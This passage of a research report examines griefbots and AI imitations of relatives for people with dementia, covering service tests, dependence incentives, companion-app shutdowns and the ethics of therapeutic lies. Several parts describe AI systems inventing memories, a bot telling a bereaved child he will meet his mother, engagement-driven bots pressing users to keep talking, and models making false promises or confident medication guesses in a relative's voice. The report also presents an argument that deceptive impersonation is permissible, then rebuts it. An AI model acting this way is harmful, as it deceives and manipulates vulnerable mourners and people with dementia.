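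Partners' wishes could conflict even if the survey percentages matched. Suppose 30% of people would want a griefbot of their partner and 30% would agree to be simulated. If the two answers were unrelated within couples, 70% of the survivors who wanted a griefbot would have had a partner who refused. Couples often share values, so the real figure might be lower, but only a survey that questioned both partners could measure it.

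### When people try one

Three-quarters of Canadians turned down a chatbot of their partner, but all 16 people who talked to a simulated relative in Boulder said they would use the technology again. The researchers described the participants' reactions as "largely positive", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. ‘Ghost’ of a Deceased Loved One* (2026).

Much of the gap comes from who took part, because Manning and colleagues accepted only people willing to try a griefbot. In a population of ten million adults, if 6% wanted a griefbot, that would be 600,000 people, and researchers could easily find 16 of them who enjoyed using one. The other 94% might dislike using one as much as they expect to.

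The people in the two studies were also judging different things. Survey respondents probably imagined a finished replica of a partner who, in many cases, was still alive. The users Li and Lan interviewed had shaped their griefbots themselves, and most had lost a grandparent or parent. People who have chosen a griefbot's memories and corrected its tone may find it less creepy than one made by a stranger.

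Some people may also hide their interest. A teacher in Guangdong told Lu and colleagues that a bereaved parent who spoke of going home to be with their child might seem "bizarre or crazy to others". Cheryl-Anne Cait, who studies bereavement at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, told CTV News that more people probably use griefbots than admit it in public. Anonymous surveys should reduce this problem, though respondents may still give the answer that feels more respectable.

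Expectations can also be wrong in the other direction. Rebecca Nolan, who was 14 when her father died, spent three months training a griefbot on recordings he had made. When she talked with it for two hours, the voice sounded exactly like him and at times felt "so amazing". The bot also described a camping trip that she was sure had never happened, and she argued with it. About an hour and a half in, she became distressed, and she never used the bot again after that conversation.

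Nolan now wishes she had never made the bot of her father. A survey taken before she built it would have counted her as willing, and a study as short as the one in Boulder would have ended before her distress began. She used to imagine telling her father about her life and hearing his replies. She told CTV News that since she made the bot, "he has been removed outside of me and lives inside of a computer". Lindemann's argument about external bonds predicts this kind of loss.

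## Tests of commercial services and the risk of dependence

Rebecca Nolan built her own griefbot and could stop using it when she wanted. Customers of a commercial service rely on the company that runs it, which can change the software, raise the price or close. The company may also earn more from people who find it hard to stop. Researchers have tested how well several services work but know much less about whether customers become dependent on them.

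### Two researchers copy themselves

In *Synthetic afterlives*, Kidd and Nieto McAvoy (2025) describe trying four services for about two days each, for a project called Synthetic Pasts. They used their own data to avoid the risk of harming someone who might be grieving. With HereAfter; Almaya; and You, Only Virtual, they played a person preparing a model of themselves for relatives to use after that person's death. With Séance AI, they played a mourner contacting an invented dead person assembled from the researchers' own messages.

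HereAfter and Almaya preserve recordings. The researchers gave each service 20 audio or video memories, which the software filed under headings such as childhood and work. When a relative asks a question, the software plays a matching clip and generates no new speech. The researchers found the categories restrictive and the resulting memories "too flat, too rigid, too tame". They also noticed that they were adjusting their tone for the relatives they imagined listening, so even a genuine recording may show someone as they wished to appear to their family.

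Séance AI and You, Only Virtual generate new replies, and they went wrong in more ways. Séance AI wrote stiffly when the researchers gave it emails, and in short sentences with emojis when they gave it WhatsApp messages, but it could not move between the two styles as a person would. It asked for the cause of death, which was drowning, and then avoided the subject in an upbeat tone. One researcher described herself to You, Only Virtual as funny, kind, energetic and devoted to her family, and her model kept repeating the description and drifted between the first and third person. The intended listener for one cloned voice complained that it was "too posh". Sometimes a service made up a memory. Nieto McAvoy (2025), in *Can you really talk to the dead using AI?*, adds that the more the researchers tried to personalise the bots, the more artificial they felt.

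The person a griefbot represents is normally dead and cannot check what it writes. In this test she chatted with the model herself and could check its replies. The test is therefore good evidence of inaccuracy, but poor evidence of how a griefbot affects mourners, because neither researcher was grieving for the person in the model. Kidd and Nieto McAvoy thought the services had too many faults to sustain an imagined dialogue with the dead, yet several of Li and Lan's interviewees took comfort in griefbots with obvious faults. The software has also improved since the researchers took their screenshots in autumn 2024, when Séance AI ran on GPT-4.

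### What the companies offer

Companies disagree about whose voice a customer may copy. Diego Felix Dos Santos had only a voice note his father sent from a hospital bed. He uploaded it to ElevenLabs, a general-purpose voice generator, and now creates new messages in his father's voice, including one that calls him by his childhood nickname, according to Reuters' *AI avatars bring comfort but can’t replace grieving* (2025). Another company, Eternos, would have turned him away. Its founder, Robert LoCascio, told Reuters that it does not copy people who cannot consent, and that it checks for consent by having customers record their voice twice.

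HereAfter AI has no separate check, but its standard service requires the person being represented to make the recordings, according to the company's *How does HereAfter work?* The company sometimes makes a custom version from older recordings.

Families can also preserve memories without buying a personal model. Remento sends older people a weekly question by text or email, and its software makes a printed book from up to a year of their spoken answers, with links to the original recordings (Fortune, 2026). The table's prices for HereAfter AI are from April 2026, and its other prices are from August or September 2025.

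| Service | What the customer supplies | Price | Whom it copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| HereAfter AI | Recorded answers and photographs | $3.99 to $7.99 a month, or $159.99 to $199.99 once | Normally, people who record themselves |
| Eternos | The represented person's own voice | Subscriptions from $25 | Only people able to consent |
| ElevenLabs | Audio of the voice | $22 a month for Dos Santos | Living or dead people |
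| Remento | Spoken answers to questions | $99, including one book | Nobody; it keeps recordings |

The companies may hold a lot of private material. Aeterna, a small grief app, collects pictures, voice samples, personality traits, "core memories" and old chat transcripts, according to its *Terms of Use & Privacy Policy* (2026). Those transcripts contain the mourner's messages as well as the dead person's. HereAfter AI promises never to sell customers' information, but the app may link recordings, purchases and usage data to a customer's identity, according to its App Store listing. A company that doesn't sell data can still study it to learn what brings people back.

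Clone-U Studios, which makes voice clones, deletes biometric data within 30 days of a customer withdrawing consent or closing the account. But a dead person cannot withdraw consent, so the rule protects them only if whoever controls the account decides to invoke it.

HereAfter AI promises to let every customer download their recordings if it closes. The family would then keep the stories but could no longer ask questions and hear an answer. The promise also depends on a failing company having enough staff and money to honour it. Remento (2025) lets customers download everything at any time, which is safer, and people who cancel can still play their recordings, according to Remento's help page. Neither arrangement would preserve a griefbot that generates its replies, because downloading the conversations would not give the customer the model that generated them.

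Families can also lose a service while the company that runs it stays in business. In *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots*, Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe (2026) report that StoryFile, which makes interactive video, had put its consumer app on a waiting list while its tools for businesses remained active.

### How a business could encourage dependence

A company that charges a subscription has a reason to want customers to visit often. One man whom Xygkou and colleagues interviewed opened a model of his father only on special days. If he visited four times a year on HereAfter AI's $7.99-a-month plan, each visit would cost him about $24, and he might well cancel, while someone who talked to the model every night probably would not. Any subscription business has this incentive, and its existence is not evidence that HereAfter AI acts on it.

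A single payment removes the company's incentive to encourage dependence, because extra visits earn it nothing. But the company must then run its servers for decades on money it has already received, which makes it more likely to close. Customers may therefore face a greater risk of losing the model.

Advertising gives companies a stronger incentive than subscriptions do to keep users talking, because every extra conversation is another chance to show an advertisement. Companies can also offer a basic version free and charge for better features. A mourner who has grown used to her mother's cloned voice during a free trial may find it painful to go back to text, and the company could charge her more because of that.

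A company could make customers dependent on its service without anyone intending it. Suppose it tests two ways for a simulated mother to end a call with her son. She either says goodnight, or says she gets lonely and asks him to ring tomorrow. If more customers renew after hearing the second version, the company will probably adopt it, perhaps without anyone checking whether those customers are coping better. Existing bots already say similar things. Nieto McAvoy recounts that when a tester told one bot she missed the dead person, it replied that it missed her too.

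She also writes that these platforms collect emotional and biometric data to keep engagement high. That is plausible, but someone testing a product from outside cannot see the company's internal targets. Kidd told Dazed that technology companies stand to gain from griefbots while "the rest of us" bear the risk. This leaves out the mourners who benefit.

Frequent use does not prove dependence either. Super Brain, a Chinese company, made an avatar of a dead man for his mother, who is in her eighties. She now has daily video calls with it and encourages it to eat well and dress warmly, according to a column in The New World (2026). She may be unable to do without the calls, or she may be continuing a habit of ringing her son every day. To tell which, a researcher would need to know whether she had tried to stop, whether the calls had replaced contact with other people, and how she felt when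 she missed one.

### Three imagined companies

In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) invented three companies, with fictional customers, to show how such services could go wrong. They considered all three products technically possible and legal at the time.

The MaNana service simulates dead grandmothers. Bianca, 35, cannot afford the €50 monthly fee, so she accepts advertisements. At first she enjoys the bot, which reproduces her grandmother Laura's accent and even her typing errors. One evening, while she is cooking carbonara from Laura's recipe, the bot advises her to order one from a delivery service, which Laura would never have done. Bianca feels she has disrespected her grandmother. She can delete her account, but she has no way to delete the bot.

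Bianca notices the advertisement because it is so unlike Laura. But if Laura had loved a particular brand of coffee, the bot could recommend it just as she would have, and Bianca might never know that the manufacturer had paid for the recommendation.

Paren't is for bereaved children. Anna, who is dying, trains a bot for her eight-year-old son Sam and corrects its replies herself. After her death, Sam mentions her in the past tense, and the bot corrects him and says she will always be there. Later it says they are about to meet in person. Sam's father thinks the app is helping and does not notice that the boy is confused. Everyone in this story means well, but Anna's consent and her checks on the bot were not enough to protect Sam.

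In the third story, Henry, a 67-year-old in palliative care, secretly makes a model of himself with a company called Stay and prepays for 20 years of service. His son Simon ignores the invitation and receives a barrage of reminders, some written by the bot. His daughter Rebecca finds the bot comforting at first, then exhausting, but feels guilty about abandoning something her father wanted. When the siblings agree to end the service, the company refuses because its contract is with Henry.

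Simon and Rebecca need different remedies. An opt-out would stop the company from contacting Simon and leave the model running for anyone else who wanted it. Rebecca wants the company to retire the model, but Henry made it partly for his grandchildren, who would lose it too. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend procedures for both opting out and retiring models, and would require consent from the person a model represents and the people meant to use it.

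After Joshua Barbeau's conversations with a griefbot of his fiancée became public in 2021, OpenAI reportedly cut off Project December's access to the language model behind it, citing OpenAI's safety rules. Project December had to suspend its service and later returned with its own technology. Customers could have lost a simulated relative because of a dispute between two companies, in which they had no say.

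Some griefbot users, such as Christi Angel and Rebecca Nolan, have reported distress, and others fear becoming dependent. Nobody appears to have documented a griefbot advertising in a dead relative's voice or a company refusing to switch one off, or to have measured dependence on griefbots clinically, so these risks remain predictions. By contrast, Michael Bommer's widow, Anett, told Reuters that his Eternos model was "just another tool" alongside photographs and letters. She had not relied on it early in her grief.

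### When the model disappears

The evidence about secondary loss, the grief at losing a model, is better, but it comes from companion apps. After Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, users described their companions as "lobotomized". When another app, Soulmate, shut down months later, some users held digital funerals. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied such endings in *"Death" of a Chatbot* by closely reading about 800 posts from five Reddit communities.

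The researchers report that more than 80,000 posts discussed endings, but that figure is probably too high. They used software to select the posts, and in a sample they checked by hand, 27 of the 68 posts the software had selected were not about an ending. Their account of how people react is based on the posts they read themselves.

Many users thought of the companion as separate from the software that produced it. When a company changed the software, they believed the real companion was still there, trapped behind the update, so they kept trying to get it back by pasting old conversations into a new chat or moving to another service. One person who did this wrote that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and called the cycle an addiction. People who believed the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. Those who spoke of the companion as a partner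 or relative grieved more intensely than those who treated it as a tool.

A griefbot could make this cycle worse. Its user already thinks, correctly, of the represented person as separate from the software. She also has the messages and recordings she used to make the first model, so she can always try again. Each failed attempt might feel like another death. On the other hand, a mourner who loses a griefbot still has her memories of a real person, whereas a companion exists only in the app. Researchers would have to study griefbot users to learn which difference matters more.

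People who chose to leave an AI companion generally coped better than those who lost one through a company's decision. One person who chose to leave had set firm rules, including no "one last message" and no replacement character, and stressed the importance of not facing it alone. But people who choose to leave may already be more ready to do so, which would make leaving by choice look less painful than it is. Leaving by choice could still be painful. A married man who uninstalled an app because he was spending too much time with its fictional knight felt empty and broken afterwards.

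Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that an ending should be explicit and, where possible, chosen by the user. They also want companies to warn people early, phase in changes and let users keep a readable record. They have not tested these proposals.

One of their suggestions is a "sunset mode", in which the companion acknowledges the coming change. This might suit an invented character, but a simulated father who announced that he had two weeks left would be acting out his death again. Some users might want that conversation because they never got to say goodbye, while someone who had sat through a long illness might dread it. The company should probably give the news in its own name and let the user decide whether to have a farewell.

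### Safeguards and their costs

A daily time limit would protect someone who talks to a griefbot for hours every night. It would also cut off someone who uses one occasionally but needs a long conversation on the anniversary of a death. Companies could let users set their own limits in advance, although the people most at risk may be least likely to do so.

Forced limits can cause distress. When Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended chat, some users described the experience as "absolute hell". The company acted after a 14-year-old died by suicide following months of intensive use, and a lawsuit alleged that the product's design had encouraged emotional dependence. The users' distress shows that a company can hurt people by removing something harmful too abruptly, but not that the ban was wrong. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that some users have nobody else to talk to, which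 was also true of some mourners in Li and Lan's study. A limit would do little for them unless they had other support.

Reminders that the user is talking to AI are easy to add, and lawmakers have begun to regulate companion chatbots. But most griefbot users already know they are talking to AI, and a reminder that interrupts a simulated mother's reply could upset them. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska also propose warning users about psychological risks before they start, as broadcasters warn viewers about flashing images. This would interrupt users less, but a single warning is easy to forget after a year of use.

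They would restrict griefbots to adults. Replika already sets its minimum age at 18, while the App Store rates HereAfter AI for ages 13 and over. Banning children from all such products would prevent a ten-year-old from asking an app to play stories her mother recorded for her. Restricting generated replies would make more sense than restricting recordings because, unlike a recording, a generated reply could tell a child that she will see her mother again.

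Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska also suggest automatically retiring griefbots that nobody has used for some time, and mention Google's policy of deleting accounts after at least two years of inactivity. But a widow may be unable to face her husband's model for three years and then want to use it. The company could warn her before deleting it, but that would conflict with the pair's recommendation that griefbot services not send notifications outside their own platforms. An exception for a plain message from the company, not written in the husband's voice, would solve this.

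Data export protects users if a company closes or raises its prices. It also lets them keep rebuilding a lost model, as some users of companion apps did, but that is a weak reason to withhold the files. The original messages and recordings often belong to the family and may be all they have left of the person. A company could make the export useful as a keepsake by putting genuine recordings and letters in a separate folder from generated conversations.

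These safeguards mostly depend on a company knowing that it is running a griefbot, but most of Li and Lan's interviewees used general assistants. When the maker of such an assistant updates its model, a simulated relative may suddenly respond differently, without anyone at the company knowing that the simulation existed.

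## Simulated relatives for people with dementia

Mourners usually choose for themselves whether to use a griefbot, but a person with dementia usually hears a simulated relative because somebody else, such as a daughter or a nurse, hopes it will calm them. Nursing homes were trying this with cassette tapes in the 1990s, and researchers have since run a few small trials of recordings. There is much less evidence about AI versions.

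### Why a familiar voice might help

Simulated presence therapy began with the observation that nursing home residents who had more family visits were less agitated and more satisfied with their lives. Relatives can't visit all day, and a resident may forget a visit soon after it ends, so a recording of them can fill some of the gaps. The speaker usually talks about events from long ago, because dementia tends to spare old memories for longer than recent ones. Staff can play the same message many times, since a resident who has forgotten it can enjoy it again.

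*Simulated presence therapy for dementia* (Abraha, Rimland and colleagues, 2020) describes two theories of why the therapy might work. In the first, shouting or pacing expresses an unmet need, which may be for contact with family. In the second, people become stressed because they no longer understand their surroundings, and a familiar voice gives them something they do understand. A daughter's voice should calm residents more than a favourite song if they need their families, but the song might work just as well if they need something familiar.

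### The Cochrane review

In their review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, Abraha and colleagues searched for controlled trials up to April 2020 and found only three, the latest from 2007. The trials enrolled 144 nursing home residents, mostly women and mostly with severe dementia, and their results cover 116 of them. Each resident received every treatment in turn.

In Camberg's trial of 54 residents, relatives recorded one side of a telephone conversation full of happy memories, and nurses played it to the resident through a headset. At other times they played a tape of someone reading neutral newspaper articles, or gave the usual care. According to the nurses' logs, the family tape reduced agitation more often than either alternative. But trained observers who did not know which treatment a resident was receiving found no difference.

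The nurses' hopes may have biased their judgement, because they knew when they were playing a tape and could have guessed which one from the resident's reaction. The observers watched on a fixed schedule, so the family tape was playing in only about 12% of their observations. This could have hidden a brief effect, but the team found no significant effect on agitation even when it analysed only the observations that included a tape. Residents looked happy more often with the family tape (11% of the time) than with the newspaper tape (2.2%), though not significantly more often than during usual care.

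Cohen-Mansfield's trial enrolled 60 residents who shouted, complained or repeated themselves several times a day. Sound recordings showed that this behaviour fell by 46% while residents watched a family video, 31% while they listened to music they liked, 56% while a research assistant kept them company, and 16% when they received no treatment. However, the nurses' ratings showed no significant effect from any treatment. The analysis covered only 32 of the 60 residents, partly because 11 had become quiet before they could complete the trial. The research assistants were strangers, so a stranger's company may help at least as much as a relative on a screen.

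Garland's trial gave 30 Australian residents a family tape, music, a tape of a psychologist reading from a gardening book, and usual care. The family tape reduced physical agitation, such as pacing, more than the gardening tape or usual care did, but not more than music. Fifteen minutes after the tapes ended, the treatments no longer differed. The family tape did not reduce verbal agitation more than the gardening tape did. The review reports that it did significantly better than usual care, but gives a P value of 0.37, which would not be significant. Some residents became more agitated and threw the headphones away, though the trial did not report how many.

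Neither trial that included music found family recordings significantly better than music, which fits the theory that people need something familiar. The trials were too small to settle the question. Music is still a useful comparison because staff can play a favourite song without leading anyone to believe a relative is present.

Abraha and colleagues rated the certainty of all this evidence as very low and drew no conclusion about whether the therapy works. The trials were small, and the researchers could not hide from residents or staff which treatment each resident was getting. Two trials analysed thousands of observations as though each came from a different person, which makes chance differences look more convincing than they are. None of the trials measured quality of life or the burden on carers.

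A 2008 review by Zetteler was more favourable. It pooled four studies and found a fairly large average benefit of 0.70 standard deviations. But Abraha and colleagues later excluded three of those studies, mostly because of their design, and Zetteler did not assess the risk of bias.

### Video messages and wearable players

The Cochrane review also excluded a larger randomised trial by Waszynski and colleagues, published in 2018, because its patients were in hospital with delirium, a sudden state of confusion. Of the 111 who completed it, 67 also had dementia. Patients watched a one-minute video message from their family, watched a one-minute nature video, or received usual care. According to *Supportive Interventions Involving Family Carers of Patients With Delirium Superimposed on Dementia*, a review of such studies, the family message produced a small but statistically significant fall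 in agitation, and the nature video worked better than usual care. Some of the benefit may therefore come from watching something pleasant. The last measurement was 30 minutes after the video, so the trial could not show a lasting effect.

Tablets have made it easier for families to record messages and for staff to play them. *The use of technology in creating individualized, meaningful activities* (Goodall, Taraldsen and Serrano, 2020) summarises a two-week study of family videos on iPads. Staff reported positive responses, but the study had only four patients and was designed to test whether the method was practical. In another study, an 83-year-old with severe vascular dementia resisted care less when staff used a family video. The nurse Lillian Hung and her team in Vancouver have since published an online toolkit for hospitals and care homes that want to use iPad videos, according to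 the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute (2020).

Memesto, a media player worn around the neck, plays family messages and music on a schedule or on demand. Shah, Basapur and colleagues (2025), in *Does an Audio Wearable Lead to Agitation Reduction in Dementia*, gave it to nine care-home residents for ten weeks after a training period. They had wanted 20 residents but recruited only nine in 13 months because of disruption and staffing problems in care homes. Caregivers' ratings of agitation fell by at least 30% for six of the nine. The study had no comparison group, and residents joined it while they were markedly agitated, so some would probably have improved anyway. The results also can't separate the effect of the messages from that of the music. Two of the eight authors worked for the company that developed the device.

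### When the recording can answer

An AI system can respond to what a person says, which is an advantage over a recording for someone who expresses distress by asking questions. If a woman asks when her daughter is coming, a recording just keeps playing, but an AI system can tell her that her daughter will visit at four. It can also stay on a subject she enjoys and respond when she becomes upset.

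However, an AI system composes its sentences during the call, so the family can't check them beforehand as they can with a recording. Suppose the woman asks her simulated daughter to come and take her home. A model that tends to agree with people might reply, "I'm on my way", and she might put on her coat and wait outside. If she asks whether she has taken her tablets, a confident guess in her daughter's voice could lead her to take them twice. The system might also contradict the real daughter, for example by making a promise in the morning that the daughter knows nothing about when she arrives.

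KindredMind, the app that answers calls in a caregiver's cloned voice, has instructions meant to prevent this. Its co-founder, Kirstin Thomas, told UsAgainstAlzheimer's that it validates the caller's feelings and then gently changes the subject, without making up new information. If Thomas's mother asks for her own mother, who died some 30 years ago, the app might ask what she loved her mother to bake. Such instructions make invented answers less likely but cannot rule them out. Thomas recommends that families call the line themselves during the free trial and try to get it to make mistakes. This is good advice, though a healthy tester may not think of everything a confused caller will ask.

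The app also alerts the caregiver if it detects words such as "fallen" or "fire". A recording cannot do that, but the alert depends on accurate speech recognition. Chan, Ng and Liu (2026), in *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, reviewed 40 studies and found that failed speech recognition was the most consistently reported technical problem. In one study, a pair of robots made nearly eight errors for every ten words that nursing home residents spoke, yet the conversations lasted almost 13 minutes on average. Such errors may do little harm in a pleasant chat, but if the app mishears "I've fallen", it may not alert the caregiver, and the person could be left without help.

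KindredMind can also speak in 15 languages, because some people with dementia go back to the language of their childhood. The app could use a daughter's voice to comfort her mother in a language the daughter never learned, but the daughter would not understand what it said.

### Companions and imitations

Most AI companions for people with dementia do not imitate anyone the person knows. ISPR's *I tested the AI that calls your elderly parents* (2025) describes inTouch, a $29.90-a-month service that lets customers sign up a "relative with dementia" for regular calls from an AI. Researchers have tested several similar systems. In South Korea, 80 people with dementia received calls from one called CLOVA CareCall. Their depression scores fell and their memory scores rose, but their attention and language did not change. CLOVA CareCall was the only voice-only system among the 40 studies that Chan,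 Ng and Liu reviewed.

A trial with 103 nursing home residents in Hong Kong tested a small humanoid robot called Kabochan. Residents with the robot caused their caregivers less distress at week 16, but their symptoms became more severe after the researchers took it away. Chan, Ng and Liu interpret this as a sign that the robot had been helping. The residents might also have been upset at losing it, much as some people grieve when a companion app shuts down. They could be more upset if a simulated husband stopped phoning them.

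Companions built on large language models can sustain longer conversations than scripted ones. In *Development and Initial Testing of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Virtual Reality Companion*, care-home residents in Canada met a virtual woman called Kiera through a headset. In their review, Chan, Ng and Liu report that sessions became 18 times longer after the developers replaced her scripted replies with GPT-3.5, rising from under three minutes to almost 54. But elsewhere in the review they describe the first figure as an average and the second as an upper limit. If so, the typical increase was smaller. They also point out that a longer conversation does not show that anyone's health improved.

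Much less research has been done on imitations of real relatives. The best-known pilot is of A.I.ways Call, which tells users that the familiar voice is AI. Researchers at Ewha Womans University found that expressions of anxiety and distress fell by about 70%, according to Branding in Asia's *‘A.I.ways Call’ Uses AI to Keep Dementia Patients Connected via Family Voices*. That article about the campaign does not give the number of participants or mention a comparison group. One participant said, "I feel reassured because you're here." This might mean that the voice can comfort people who know it is AI, or that the participant had not taken in that it was AI.

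*SPASCA* has a talking head that can resemble a familiar caregiver. Its developers first had experts review their prototypes, and by October 2025 they were evaluating it with people with dementia, according to A\*STAR's *A tireless friend in dementia care* (2025). They had worked hard on matching the head's lip movements to its speech, but this mattered less to users than they had expected.

KindredMind is already on sale, from 179 Canadian dollars a month. Its listing on the software review site G2 mentions validation in a 2024 randomised trial, but it is unclear from the listing whether the trial tested the app or simulated presence therapy in general. Thomas says her mother called less often once the app was answering the calls, but she is describing one family and sells the product.

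No published trial appears to have tested an AI imitation of a real relative on people with dementia. Chan, Ng and Liu do not describe any of the 40 studies they reviewed as doing this. They covered English-language papers published up to March 2026, so they could have missed newer or unpublished work. Evidence from generic companions such as Kiera cannot fill the gap, because those companions do not lead people to expect a relative to come home.

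### A woman who asks for her husband

Ruth, an imaginary care-home resident, asks every morning where her husband Alan is, though he died six years ago. *The friend she needs to call* (Tober, 2026) describes a real resident, "Margaret", who said each morning that she had to ring Tommy, a childhood friend who had died 20 years earlier. Tober had heard this about 30 times while studying AI companions in Ottawa care homes. The worker helping Margaret with breakfast had eleven other residents to see before lunch.

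Ruth's carers have at least four options. Researchers do not appear to have compared them directly, so the table gives likely effects.

| Response | Immediate distress | Later confusion | Trust | Burden on staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her that Alan died | Possibly severe, and repeated each morning | Low if she remembers; otherwise she asks again | Staff have been honest, though she may not believe them | A short answer, then perhaps a long time comforting her |
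| Ask her about Alan | Often eases, unless she insists on an answer | Low, because nobody has told her anything false | Mostly safe, though she may feel brushed off | Several minutes every morning |
| Play an old recording of him | May comfort or upset her | She may think he is on the telephone | Depends on how staff introduce it | Low, but someone should watch her reaction |
| Place an AI call from "Alan" | May ease quickly, because he answers | High if he says he is coming | Serious damage if she finds out | Low during the call, possibly high afterwards |

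Whether to tell Ruth the truth depends on what she can retain. In the early stages of dementia, she might need only a gentle reminder, and hiding her husband's death would insult her. Later, she might forget he had died and hear the news each morning as if for the first time. Thomas argues that honesty could make her own mother grieve 50 times a day. Dementia services once routinely corrected people using reality orientation, a method that repeats facts such as the date. Trials found mild, short-term gains in thinking but no significant reduction in behavioural symptoms overall, and using the method mechanically may make some people more agitated, according to *The Hyperactivity–Impulsivity–Irritiability–Disinhibition–Aggression–Agitation Domain in Alzheimer's Disease*.

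Asking about Alan is usually a better start. A carer might say, "You're missing him this morning. How did you two meet?" This responds to what Ruth feels without claiming that he is alive. It may not work if she wants to know why he is late, and it takes time that staff may not have.

A birthday video or an old voicemail would let her hear words Alan really spoke. But relatives made most of the recordings in the trials, with staff or volunteers standing in for a few, and none came from dead husbands. Hearing a daughter describe a family holiday is different from hearing Alan say he'll be home at six. Staff would need to choose the clip carefully and could introduce it as an old recording.

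An AI call is the only option that gives Ruth the answer she wants. The simulated Alan might tell her that he is at work and will see her at teatime, and she might then eat her breakfast happily. But at teatime she may remember enough to wait for him. If she asks a different nurse about him, that nurse must either support the story or tell her it isn't true. On a clearer morning, Ruth might also say, "But I was at your funeral." The model could then deny the funeral, invent an explanation or say that it is not Alan, any of which could frighten her.

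Staff could also use an AI companion that talks about Alan without pretending to be him. Tober imagines one that asks Margaret about her treehouse as patiently the 32nd time she tells the story as the first. Tober wants users to know that the device is not a person, and leaves open how it should respond when Margaret asks to ring Tommy. Such a companion could give Ruth most of what a patient carer offers, at any hour. Staff should try it, along with music, before considering a simulated husband, because the companion carries fewer risks and there is no evidence that a simulated husband would work better.

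### The argument from comfort

Lying to people with dementia is already common. *When the Past is the Present*, Wheaton's presentation on AI for people who believe they are living in an earlier period of their lives, reports that about 96% of care staff admit to having done it at least once, though this does not show how often they lie. Professionals call lies told to prevent distress "therapeutic lies". These range from going along with a mistaken belief to stating something false.

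In the thesis *A Duty to Deceive?*, Nofal (2023) uses current practice to defend AI imitations of a spouse or relative. If today's deceptions are permissible, Nofal argues, then an imitation is too, because it does no additional harm to anyone:

1. The person with dementia is better off, because the imitation fits what they already believe, feel and want. A nurse's excuse might leave them unsatisfied.
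2. The imitated person is very unlikely to suffer. On many theories of wellbeing the dead cannot be harmed, and people with dementia rarely form new impressions of anyone.
3. Society faces no new problem, because current lies already affect relatives and trust in medicine in similar ways.

Nofal argues that we have no duty to avoid deceiving people with dementia, because they cannot perceive the world accurately, and that today's deceptions are therefore permissible.

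The comparison with current practice doesn't account for how many more false statements an AI call could involve. A nurse who says "He's not here just now" makes one vague statement, while a 20-minute call could contain dozens of specific false ones, and the home could repeat it daily for years. The second step also depends on the stage of the illness. Ruth may forget the details of a call but still feel that Alan was short with her.

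The last part of the argument would justify too much. Someone who mistakenly believes her husband is alive can still know that she is in pain, dislikes a particular carer or wants to stay in bed. If one mistaken belief removed the duty to be honest with her, staff would also be allowed to lie to her about her money or her medicine.

### The argument from dignity

Opponents of deception argue that telling someone the truth treats her as a person who is entitled to understand her own life. On this view, an AI call that keeps Ruth calm wrongs her even if she never finds out, because her carers are managing her instead of treating her as an equal. The call also takes away her chance to mourn Alan, which some people with dementia can still do with support.

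Some philosophers who draw on disability studies reply that telling the truth is not always respectful. If Ruth believes that Alan is alive and nobody can persuade her otherwise, repeatedly correcting her treats her experience as a fault to fix. This is a good reason not to argue with her, but it does not by itself justify impersonating Alan.

KindredMind cites validation therapy as one of its foundations. *Alzheimer's disease*, an article on the history and ethics of the illness, contrasts two approaches. The gerontologist Naomi Feil emphasises the person's dignity, and her form of validation is largely about reflecting the person's feelings. The psychologist Sven Lind instead favours building an illusory world around the person's past. When KindredMind asks a caller for a fond memory of her mother, the words follow Feil's approach, but the cloned voice leads the caller to believe that she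 is talking to her daughter. According to the article, even people with advanced dementia often sense whether a speaker is genuine. If so, a cloned voice might unsettle someone who could not explain what was wrong with it.

The app can also answer as an assistant, which might say that Kirstin is in a meeting and will ring in an hour. Thomas recommends this for people with mild impairment, who would know that an imitation of her voice was not her. The assistant gives the same reassurance without impersonating her, so it should be the first choice for anyone it satisfies. A trial comparing the two voices would show how much comfort the imitation adds.

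### What people with dementia say

Wheaton cites a 2011 study in which Day and colleagues found that people living with dementia might accept a lie if it served the person's best interests, was well meant and went unnoticed. An AI call may meet the first two conditions, but nobody can guarantee that the person won't notice the lie, especially over hundreds of calls. The study's participants must have been well enough to discuss the question. They were partly judging what others might do to them later, and their views could change.

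People with dementia have mixed views on AI companions. In *MindTalker* (Xygkou, Ang and colleagues, 2024), participants testing a chatbot designed for people with dementia liked its novelty and wanted it to be more personal, but stressed that it could not replace human contact. Six of the ten residents who tried the later version of Kiera were willing to talk to it again. In an Italian study of 20 people with dementia, half saw a role for a virtual assistant called Anne, and problems with speech recognition reduced users' trust in it.

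Some people confide in an AI companion because nobody else has time to listen. One woman in Tober's study sang her wedding song to the AI and said afterwards that she rarely opened up like that because the people around her were too busy. This suggests that she wanted a listener. None of these companions posed as a relative, so users' willingness to talk to them does not mean they would accept a simulated husband or daughter.

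### Conditions for use

In 2006 James and colleagues proposed guidelines for therapeutic lies, which Wheaton suggests as a starting point for AI. Under the guidelines, staff should lie only as a last resort and in the person's best interests. They should also have consent, involve the family and be consistent. Consent is difficult when the person may no longer have the capacity to give it. Involving the family matters more with AI, because Ruth's son might be distressed to walk in on her talking to a simulation of his dead father.

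Wheaton thinks AI might be more consistent than a changing group of carers. It would sound the same every day, but a model can give different answers to the same question. The carers would also still need to know what Ruth had heard, so someone would have to read a summary of each call and pass on any promises.

ARIIA's *Simulated Presence Therapy* (2022), guidance from an Australian aged-care research organisation, recommends choosing participants carefully, monitoring their responses closely and perhaps involving a trained practitioner. This advice is for short, simple recordings, so AI calls need more safeguards. A carer should stay with the person during the first calls. The system should never promise a visit, discuss medicines or money, or encourage anyone to leave the building. Staff should end the calls if the person becomes more agitated, starts waiting for the relative or loses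 interest in real visitors. If the person sincerely asks whether the caller is really their relative, the system should not insist that it is.

Carers could still use a system with all these limits for the wrong purpose. Wheaton points out that a carer might use the same AI to comfort someone who is distressed or to keep residents quiet before a busy shift. KindredMind can ring a person in the early evening, before the usual anxiety begins. A daughter who arranges this on the days she cannot visit may spare her mother an hour of fear, but if a care home did it for every resident each night, staff might never notice that a resident was calling out because she was in pain.

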